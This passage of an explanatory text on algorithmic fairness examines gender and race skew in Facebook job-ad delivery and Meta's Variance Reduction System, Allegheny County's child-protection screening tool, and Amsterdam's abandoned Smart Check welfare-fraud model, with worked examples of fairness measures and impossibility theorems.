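If a firm bids $1 per click and a person has a 1% chance of clicking, the first part of the score is 1 cent, or $10 per thousand views. The formula has no term for sex, but both the competing bids and the predicted response can differ between men and women.

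### Equal interest at different prices

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women open the app once each. Both groups are equally interested in a job ad, but shops offer more to advertise to women. The table leaves out the quality score.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking on the job ad | 1% | 1% |
| Job ad's offer per thousand views | $10 | $10 |
| Best rival offer per thousand views | evenly spread from $0 to $12.50 | evenly spread from $0 to $25 |
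| Auctions the job ad wins | 80% | 40% |
| People who see the job ad | 800 | 400 |

Two-thirds of the audience is male. If women were a quarter more likely than men to click, roughly as in the field test, the ad would be worth $12.50 per thousand views by women and would win half of the auctions to reach them. It would still reach only 500 women, compared with 800 men.

The advertiser might not notice the difference in price. If the winner pays the best rival offer, the advertiser pays an average of $5 per thousand views for both sexes, because its job ad wins only when rivals offer less than $10. Lambrecht and Tucker's advertiser likewise paid almost the same for each click, 12.086 cents for men and 12.087 for women. But Facebook recommended bidding about 5 cents more for women overall and about 10 cents more for women aged 35 to 44, the age group with the widest gap in views.

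They call this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not observe the auctions. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect of spending more directly by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. Similarly, doubling the bid in the example above would win all the auctions for men and 80% of those for women, reducing the male share from 67% to 56%.

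### Small early differences in clicks

Live updating can unbalance an audience even when prices are equal. Suppose men and women both have a 2% chance of clicking, and the platform first shows an ad to 200 of each. The ad should get about four clicks from each sex, but in roughly six launches out of seven, one sex will click more than the other by chance.

Say five men and three women click. The platform now estimates a click rate of 2.5% for men and 1.5% for women. If it always chooses the group with the higher estimate, the next 10,000 views go to men. About 200 of them click, and the estimate for men falls to the correct 2.0%. The estimate for women stays at 1.5% because no more women have seen the ad. This is the selective labels problem again, and it could arise within hours.

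A small real difference can have the same effect. If 2.1% of men and 2.0% of women would click, a platform that always favours the group more likely to click will show the ad only to men. Real auctions are less extreme because competing bids vary between users, so some women would still see the ad. Their clicks would gradually correct the estimate. A bonus for unfamiliar groups, like the one in Li and colleagues' hiring study, would speed up that correction.

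In Lambrecht and Tucker's smaller test on Instagram, the platform showed the STEM ad 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. Women clicked less than half as often as men, which may explain the gap, but their rate of 0.27% amounts to only about four clicks. Clicks from women also cost nearly twice as much, so price could be the cause instead.

### Predictions made before anyone clicks

Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook predicted who would like an ad from its content, before it had any responses. To test this, they ran ads that differed only in content, with the same budget and targeting, at the same time so that each faced the same competition from other advertisers. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was more than 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the pictures. With blank images and no text, the bodybuilding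 ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male.

Users might still have caused this by clicking on one ad and ignoring the other. To test this, the researchers swapped the pictures on two ads that had been running for six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had reversed, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

The researchers also made pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. When the ads were targeted at all US users, those with invisible pictures of stereotypically male interest were shown to an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for invisible pictures of stereotypically female interest. Visible versions of the same pictures gave similar results. Users could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's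 software was almost certainly classifying the images.

These experiments separate Facebook's predictions from users' responses to these ads, but they do not show where the predictions came from. Facebook had presumably learned them from earlier clicks, and the predictions for cosmetics may have been accurate.

Accurately predicting who will click is a weaker defence when the ad is for a job. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male. In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Even if men click more often on lumber ads, a woman who wants such a job is much less likely to hear of it.

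The higher price of advertising to women can't explain these differences, because all the job ads competed for the same people with the same budget. Lambrecht and Tucker showed that women's actual clicks in the STEM test gave Facebook no reason to prefer men. But these results leave open the possibility that Facebook's software classified the STEM ad as one for men from the start, which could have produced a similar gap.

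### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The first large correction came through a housing case. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of discriminating in how it delivered housing ads, and the two sides settled. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and developed a Variance Reduction System. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

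For each ad, the system compares two figures. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad views that people in the target audience received over the past 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular ad. For sex, the variance is

½ × (|men's eligible ratio − men's delivery ratio| + |women's eligible ratio − women's delivery ratio|).

In the price example, both eligible ratios are 50% and men got 66.7% of the views, so the variance is 16.7%. The system measures the variance repeatedly while an ad runs and raises or lowers the bids for particular users to reduce it. The software that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of each user but not their sex or race. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes. St George's made a similar inference from surnames and birthplaces, though it used the result to penalise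 applicants.

The job ad in the example could reach zero variance in two ways. Doubling the bid for women would show the ad to 800 people of each sex but raise the cost from $6 to $12. Halving the bid for men would show it to 400 of each, so 400 fewer men and no more women would see it. The settlement permits this second method, known as levelling down, because it limits the variance without preventing a fall in total views.

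The system also counts views instead of people. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) points out that if 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the system records perfect equality.

### Compliance reports and an outside audit

Meta agreed to targets for housing ads with at least 1,000 views. Variance had to be below 10% by sex for 91.7% of these ads and by race for 81%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, issued five compliance reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Imana and colleagues explain that Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. It had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads, so it could catch mistakes in the calculations more easily than mistakes in the data.

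The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If views of housing ads are similarly concentrated, Meta could meet the race target while leaving most views uncorrected, although nobody has shown that it did so.

Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of the system, using 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs that tested sex, the variance was under 5% even without the system, so there was less to correct.

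With Meta's correction on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. An ad for a hair product reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons. Imana and colleagues then divided the budget equally among four groups (Black and white men and women) and ran a separate campaign for each. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

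The system did much less for ads labelled as employment. Without it, the hair-product ad had an audience that was 60–65% Black. The housing label reduced this to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%, but the employment label reduced it only to 55–60%. This comparison used one ad and three audiences and covered only race, so it doesn't show how well the system balances men and women in real job ads.

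Employers can't split their own budgets between the sexes. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ads because its rules did not allow job ads to exclude either sex. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still prohibits choosing a sex for job ads that reach the United States, Canada or Europe. The rule stops employers from excluding women, but also from compensating when the platform shows women the ad less often. Meta could split the budgets itself, since it already estimates its users' demographics.

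It is unclear whether the Variance Reduction System is still running. The agreement the Justice Department announced in January 2023 provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, and neither side appears to have said publicly what happened afterwards. On 9 July, Meta still required American advertisers to label job ads, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. This is weak evidence that the system is still running, because the label also triggers the restrictions on targeting.

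### Rulings in France and the Netherlands

The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in six countries, including France and the Netherlands. KVIA, an American broadcaster, reports that Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Global Witness and two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, took the matter to the Défenseur des droits, France's rights watchdog.

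On 10 October 2025 the French rights watchdog ruled that Facebook's system indirectly discriminated by treating users differently because of their sex. Meta rejected the decision in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Kumararajah, in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*, writes that Meta had three months to outline corrective measures. It is unclear whether Meta did so.

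The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had failed to show that its advertising algorithm does not discriminate by sex, and that Facebook must revise the algorithm. Making Meta responsible for producing the evidence helps complainants significantly, because they can see the audience an ad reached but not the bids and predictions that selected it.

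## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Researchers who study child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had much better data than Meta's critics. They have had each family's score, the county's decision, and what happened to the children. They still disagree about whether the score made decisions fairer, partly because they compare it with different alternatives.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gets thousands of calls a year from people worried about a child. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, the county's call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the county investigated 44% of such reports between 2010 and 2019. An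 investigation can bring a family help, but it is intrusive and sometimes ends with a court removing the child. About half of the reports involved a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of residents are Black.

Screeners could look up a family's history in the county's databases, but they had little guidance on how to use that history, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. In an Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, Erin Dalton, who runs the county's Department of Human Services, said nobody should have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into one score. The county wanted better, more consistent decisions, and GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*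 (2022) adds that reducing racial bias was a major reason for adopting the tool. The county was also unusually careful. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) mentions an ethical analysis before the launch and an independent evaluation after it.

### What the score predicts

The first version contained two learned models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Both used county records about the child, the parents and other people on the report, including past child-protection cases, criminal records, public mental-health care and welfare benefits, but neither used race.

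The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases. Screeners saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the software displayed a "mandatory" flag, and the county would investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception.

Both labels are proxies for maltreatment. Caseworkers and a judge decide whether a child enters foster care, and someone such as a teacher or a neighbour decides whether to make a new report. That person may report Black families more readily for the same behaviour.

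Showing only the highest score among the children in a family also counts against large families. Scores from 18 to 20 cover 15% of cases. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of a score that high, and a family with three would have a 39% chance. The real difference is smaller because siblings share most of their records. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found that reports involving Black children tend to involve more children, so the rule may widen the racial gap a little even though it doesn't use race. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, have objected that technical choices like these are policy decisions about which families to investigate.

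### Why poorer families are more visible

Suppose two parents are equally depressed. One sees a private therapist, and the county has no record of it. The other goes to a public clinic, and the county uses those visits to calculate the score. The model has more data on the second parent only because that parent relied on the county for treatment.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed and interviewed 13 of the county's screeners and supervisors in 2021. Nine of them said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. The county has responded to this kind of criticism in its published FAQ, which says that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits.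 This is evidence that the tool doesn't simply penalize families for being on welfare. But a supervisor pointed out that these families may also have more of the other records that raise a score, such as public mental-health care.

Contact with the agency can also raise a family's later scores, because past child-protection cases are an input. One caseworker described closing a case after an investigation found nothing wrong, only for an anonymous caller to repeat the allegation and the tool to rate the family as high risk again. This feedback loop is weaker than the one in the policing models, because the tool scores a family again only after a new report.

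### Comparing the tool with three alternatives

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on the score alone, in which the county investigated every child who scored at least 15. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see the score, investigated 62% of Black children and 53% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

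The county then told the researchers that it had used different data for its own analysis, and that the identifiers in the researchers' data sometimes confused one child with another. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with the county's data in their *Extended Analysis*. The gap was still larger for the score alone (17.9 points) than for the workers (7.1 points), so the main result held. The finding that the score was more accurate than the workers did not hold, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine from their data which was better.

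In the corrected data, the score alone would also have led to many more investigations, covering 59% of Black and white children instead of the actual 47%. This complicates the comparison but probably doesn't explain the result. If the county had investigated only children with the mandatory flag, it would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still larger than the workers' gap, despite far fewer investigations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) held the number of investigations constant and also found a larger gap for the score alone.

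The workers Cheng and colleagues interviewed mostly said they had not set out to narrow the gap. They considered the allegation itself, which they thought the score handled badly, and cared more about a child's immediate safety than about the next two years. In one case, the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody. Five caseworkers did say they took race into account by allowing for prejudice among the people who file reports.

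Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screening before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports, mainly of neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap shrank from 6.4 points to about half that. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county and have interests in a data-analytics company, so the evaluation is not independent.

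The table shows the gap in investigation rates, in percentage points, for all three sets of results. Stapleton and colleagues counted individual children, while the others counted reports. Fogliato and colleagues compared reports involving Black children with all other reports.

| | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues, 2015–2018 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
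| Fogliato and colleagues, 2015–2017 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2010–2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

A score with a wide racial gap can still narrow the gap in workers' decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the county receives 100 reports about Black families, 50 of them with high scores, and 100 about white families, 25 of them with high scores. Before the tool, workers investigate 80% of the high-scoring Black families but only 60% of the high-scoring white ones. The tool prompts them to investigate 80% of both. They investigate 20% of low-scoring families throughout, so the gap between the overall investigation rates for Black and white families falls from 20 percentage points to 15.

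| | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Score alone | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The tool helps here because the workers had overlooked some high-scoring white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues similarly found that most of the improvement was among reports scoring 18 to 20, where the racial gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. They credit the flag that makes investigation the default. The tool also reduced the variance in individual racial gaps among 29 screeners by nearly four-fifths.

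So it can be true both that the tool reduced the gap and that workers kept it from being much larger. The score-alone comparison is the right one for a county that is thinking of automating decisions to save money, as some critics fear, or of making overrides harder. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss it as purely theoretical because Allegheny County never meant the tool to work without people. A county deciding whether to adopt a tool needs the comparison with its existing practice.

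The evidence that the tool improved on existing practice is weaker than the evidence that the score alone would have been worse. Stapleton and colleagues found almost no change after the tool was introduced, and Fogliato and colleagues found none. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement, and Rittenhouse and colleagues had five more years of data from before the tool. But even in the longer study, the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned. The reduction lasted only among the highest-scoring reports.

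A smaller gap may not be fairer if one group's children are in more danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at errors. The share of reports that the county dismissed but that were followed by foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. The false positive share, meaning investigations with no foster care within six months, fell from 37.0% to 35.6% for white children and from 42.8% to 41.2% for Black children. This share rose among the highest-scoring reports, where the flag led to more investigations. Both rely on foster care as proof that a child was in danger, so any bias in decisions to remove children also biases these measures.

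Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in another child-protection agency, found that access to a score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4% of the children there were Black. Allegheny County also uses a score to allocate housing to homeless people. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) found that housing decisions moved closer to the score, which was similar across racial groups, but the racial gap in who got housing did not fall. Some people had too little data for a score and took a survey instead, and racial groups also differed on eligibility factors such as chronic homelessness.

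### When the tool showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Database queries returned zero for some values that were not zero, so a parent with a long history could appear to have none. Most errors were small, and the screeners did not know about them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and used the fault to test whether screeners simply followed the scores they saw.

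Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. The investigators, who do not see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited and for only 15% of the others. The workers had evidently recognised many families who needed help even though their displayed score was too low.

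Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. In the later paper, Fogliato and colleagues found signs that a wrong flag made an investigation more likely and that these investigations were less likely to lead to services, but they had only 41 such reports and could not be sure. The flag stops workers from overlooking high-scoring white families, but if Fogliato and colleagues are right, it also makes a wrong score harder to overrule.

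This fault was probably easier to catch than most, because the workers could still look up the records it hid and knew what the caller had said. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access mattered, as did the workers' experience of making decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later may rely on the score more. The fault also did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that the recalculated scores don't capture.

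Human review did more here than at the hospital with the cost-based score, where doctors barely changed the racial make-up of the programme. One reason may be that the screeners had to judge every report anyway and could disagree with most scores without anyone's permission. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that screeners almost never learned what happened to the families, so they could not find out which overrides had been mistakes and learn from them.

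Human review also cannot correct for cases that nobody reports. A caseworker told Cheng and colleagues about a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals. His dentist had known for years that he was missing appointments but never reported the family, and the caseworker attributed this to race. A screener can discount a flimsy report about a Black family but, with or without the score, cannot screen a white family that nobody has reported.

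### Later versions and current use

In November 2018 the county replaced the original model with a second version, which dropped welfare benefits as an input and added birth records, according to Cheng and colleagues. Dropping benefits answered one criticism, though other county records can still act as proxies for poverty. The county also added a low-risk label that recommends against investigating, and in October 2019 it loosened the label's criteria to cover more families. Supervisors don't have to approve exceptions to this label, so it is easier to overrule than the high-risk flag.

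A third version of the tool followed in 2019, after the available data changed. It was still the latest in July 2026, when Rittenhouse and colleagues published their study, which describes the tool as part of the county's normal screening process. This version predicts only foster care, not new reports, so its label no longer depends directly on who gets reported again. Most of the published evidence on overrides comes from the first version, and workers may respond differently to the current one.

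Other places have been more hesitant. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey in which 26 states had considered using predictive software in child protection. Oregon has since stopped using its tool and California has abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that such concerns should not automatically rule out a tool, but they warn other agencies not to expect the same results as Allegheny, particularly from a score without a default decision.

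## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to pick out the welfare applications that needed investigation. The city compared it with human workers before launch, whereas researchers compared Allegheny County's tool with human workers mostly after it was in use. Amsterdam also made fairness between groups a condition for using the model. The city found a bias against migrants in testing, corrected it, and tried the model on real applications in 2023. The model then wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

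Most public information about the project comes from a joint investigation by three news organisations. The city gave them several versions of the model and its test results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the statistics. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), written for MIT Technology Review and also carried by the Pulitzer Center, tells the story of the project.

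Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2023, four years after work on Smart Check began, Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam said it had never run code to test for such bias.

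Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said this could mean that the city had "wrongly harassed people". The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

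### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 past investigations

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Smart Check was designed to take over this first step. It used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for these traits, such as postcodes.

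The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and sometimes from pairs of inputs. Training determines how much to add for one address, two addresses and so on, and anyone can plot these amounts as a curve. The total becomes a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city would investigate applications that scored above 0.56. An official could see why an applicant had a high score. But the curves don't show which groups tend to have several addresses or few assets, so the city could detect bias only by comparing results between groups.

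The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

Labels of this kind can carry caseworkers' prejudices into a model, as Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. At DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, staff who selected students by hand for home visits picked those with a non-European migration background six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. The definition of fraud also matters. If people who speak little Dutch make more mistakes on forms, and officials record those mistakes as fraud, a model will learn to flag people who speak little Dutch.

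### The objections of the Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members including benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city first presented its plans to the group in autumn 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told Guo and colleagues.

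In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to using applicants' year of birth. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an article on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with getting potentially discriminatory variables removed. The city dropped age and reduced the number of inputs, but went ahead with the model.

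### One model, biased in both directions

In May 2022 the city ran the first version and found that it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

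The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the four measures. Dutch applicants fared worse only on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing to justify an investigation.

The groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group that was worth investigating, help explain this. In the table, the false positive share is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the whole group, and the false positive rate is the same number divided by only those not worth investigating. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion of the group that was not worth investigating. That is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants, so the base rates are about 60% and 47%.

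These figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so they probably describe past investigations or some other selected group. They depend on whom the city had investigated and how it had labelled the results, so they don't show what share of Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants do something wrong.

The table also shows how many cases the model missed. It correctly flagged 35.36% of the non-Dutch group (53.04 minus 17.68) and 20.88% of the Dutch group. Given the base rates, it caught 59% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating and 44% of the Dutch ones, so the false negative rates were 41% and 56%.

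A single equation links all these figures. Call the base rate *p* and the false discovery rate *d*. Among the people flagged, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is *d*/(1−*d*). Counted as shares of the whole group, the wrong flags are (1−*p*) × the false positive rate, and the correct flags are *p* × (1 − the false negative rate). The ratio must be the same either way, which gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1−*p*) × *d*/(1−*d*) × (1 − false negative rate).

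For non-Dutch applicants this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44, and for Dutch applicants it is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26. Both match the table. Although non-Dutch applicants had a lower false discovery rate, the product is higher for them because they had a higher base rate and the model caught a larger share of the cases among them.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, so that each would carry the same burden of wrongful investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as measuring the model's efficiency without adequately accounting for the effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share was also practical because the city could calculate it without knowing whether the people it did not investigate had committed fraud.

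Under the city's definition, applicants who had done nothing wrong could still be worse off for not being Dutch. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group in the table, the burden would be equal by that definition. But a smaller share of the non-Dutch group should be left alone, so the model would flag 37% of the people in that share, compared with 28% in the Dutch group.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

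Alexandra Chouldechova proved a theorem in 2017 that follows from the equation above. If two groups have different base rates and a yes-or-no rule has the same false discovery rate in both, above 0% and below 100%, then its false positive and false negative rates cannot both match across the groups. When *d* and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, only *p*/(1−*p*) differs on the right-hand side, so the false positive rates must differ too.

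Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related theorem for scores in 2016. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group in a strict sense, so that 70% of the people in the group who score 0.7 turn out to be worth investigating, and likewise for every other score.
- People who are worth investigating have the same average score in both groups.
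- People who are not worth investigating have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone worth investigating and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the average score is *y* for those worth investigating and *x* for the others. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *p*, so *p* = *p* × *y* + (1−*p*) × *x*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−*y*). Two groups with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if both sides are zero, which means that *x* is 0 and *y* is 1.

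So the theorems rule out having certain measures equal all at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that, when base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase it in the false discovery rate, the share flagged, or both. This does not follow from either theorem, and it is false. Here is the first model next to an invented one for applicants with the same base rates:

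| | First model, non-Dutch | First model, Dutch | Invented model, non-Dutch | Invented model, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53% | 35% | 45% | 45% |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| False positive share | 18% | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 26% | 37% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 41% | 56% | 50% | 36% |

The hypothetical model closes three of the gaps and narrows the other two. It would have to recognise Dutch cases better than the real model did, which might require data the city did not have, but no theorem rules it out.

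Lighthouse Reports is more convincing about what happens when developers only shift flags from one group to another. If they flag fewer non-Dutch applicants, they will usually drop the most doubtful cases first, which lowers that group's already lower false discovery rate. Flagging more Dutch applicants brings in more doubtful cases and raises the Dutch rate, which was already higher. The gap in false positive rates then narrows while the gap in false discovery rates widens, as happened in Amsterdam.

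### Reweighting the past cases

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some examples count more and others less. It had no nationality column to delete, but some of the model's 15 inputs were evidently acting as proxies for nationality. In the hiring example in the section on Amazon, the penalty for "softball" would have vanished if the managers had hired equal shares of each sex. Reweighting creates that equality artificially.

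Suppose a city has investigated 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one, and labelled 40 of the Western group and 60 of the non-Western group as worth investigating. The following weights remove the difference between the two rates.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
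| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality is uncorrelated with the label. An input that improved the model's predictions only because it correlated with nationality no longer improves them, so the fitting process no longer favors it. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of these four kinds of case in the same directions.

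In tests before the change, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. After the change, the difference almost vanished. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told Guo and colleagues that the team could continue "because it was fair".

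The reweighted model was fair by only one measure and for only one characteristic. The city did not try to correct the bias against men, who had been 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Reweighting substantially increased the gap in false discovery rates. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased that difference too. The city later said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

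Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants on average could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, and that a correction for migrant women could hide unfair treatment of those in certain postcodes. Smaller groups are also harder to check. Weerts gives the example of a data set with only ten women's CVs, where selecting one more or one fewer woman changes the women's selection rate by ten percentage points.

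Reweighting also depends on a guess about the labels. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, the new weights corrected for some of that prejudice. If those applicants did make more paperwork errors, the weights made the model ignore a real difference, which a city might still want for the sake of equal treatment. Weerts points out that a data set cannot show which explanation is right, because that depends on how the labels were produced.

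### The 2023 pilot

During the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. A flag could now lead to an investigation, whereas flags in earlier tests had no consequences for the applicant.

The model flagged more people for investigation than the old process did, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch ones. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

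The published accounts of Smart Check differ on several basic facts. One of these accounts is its entry in *Researchworthiness*, part of the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website that describes algorithms in public use.

| | Pilot dates, 2023 | Human part in the screening | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse Reports | June to August | None; the model "fully replaced" the old screening | More investigations, flags hardly more accurate |
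| Guo and colleagues | Planned to start in March | A person reviewed the same applications in parallel | More flags, no better than caseworkers |
| Algorithm Register | April to July | Enforcement staff checked each flagged application before a full investigation | Only claims from before the pilot |
| Openresearch.amsterdam | April to August | The model supported staff | Apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives |

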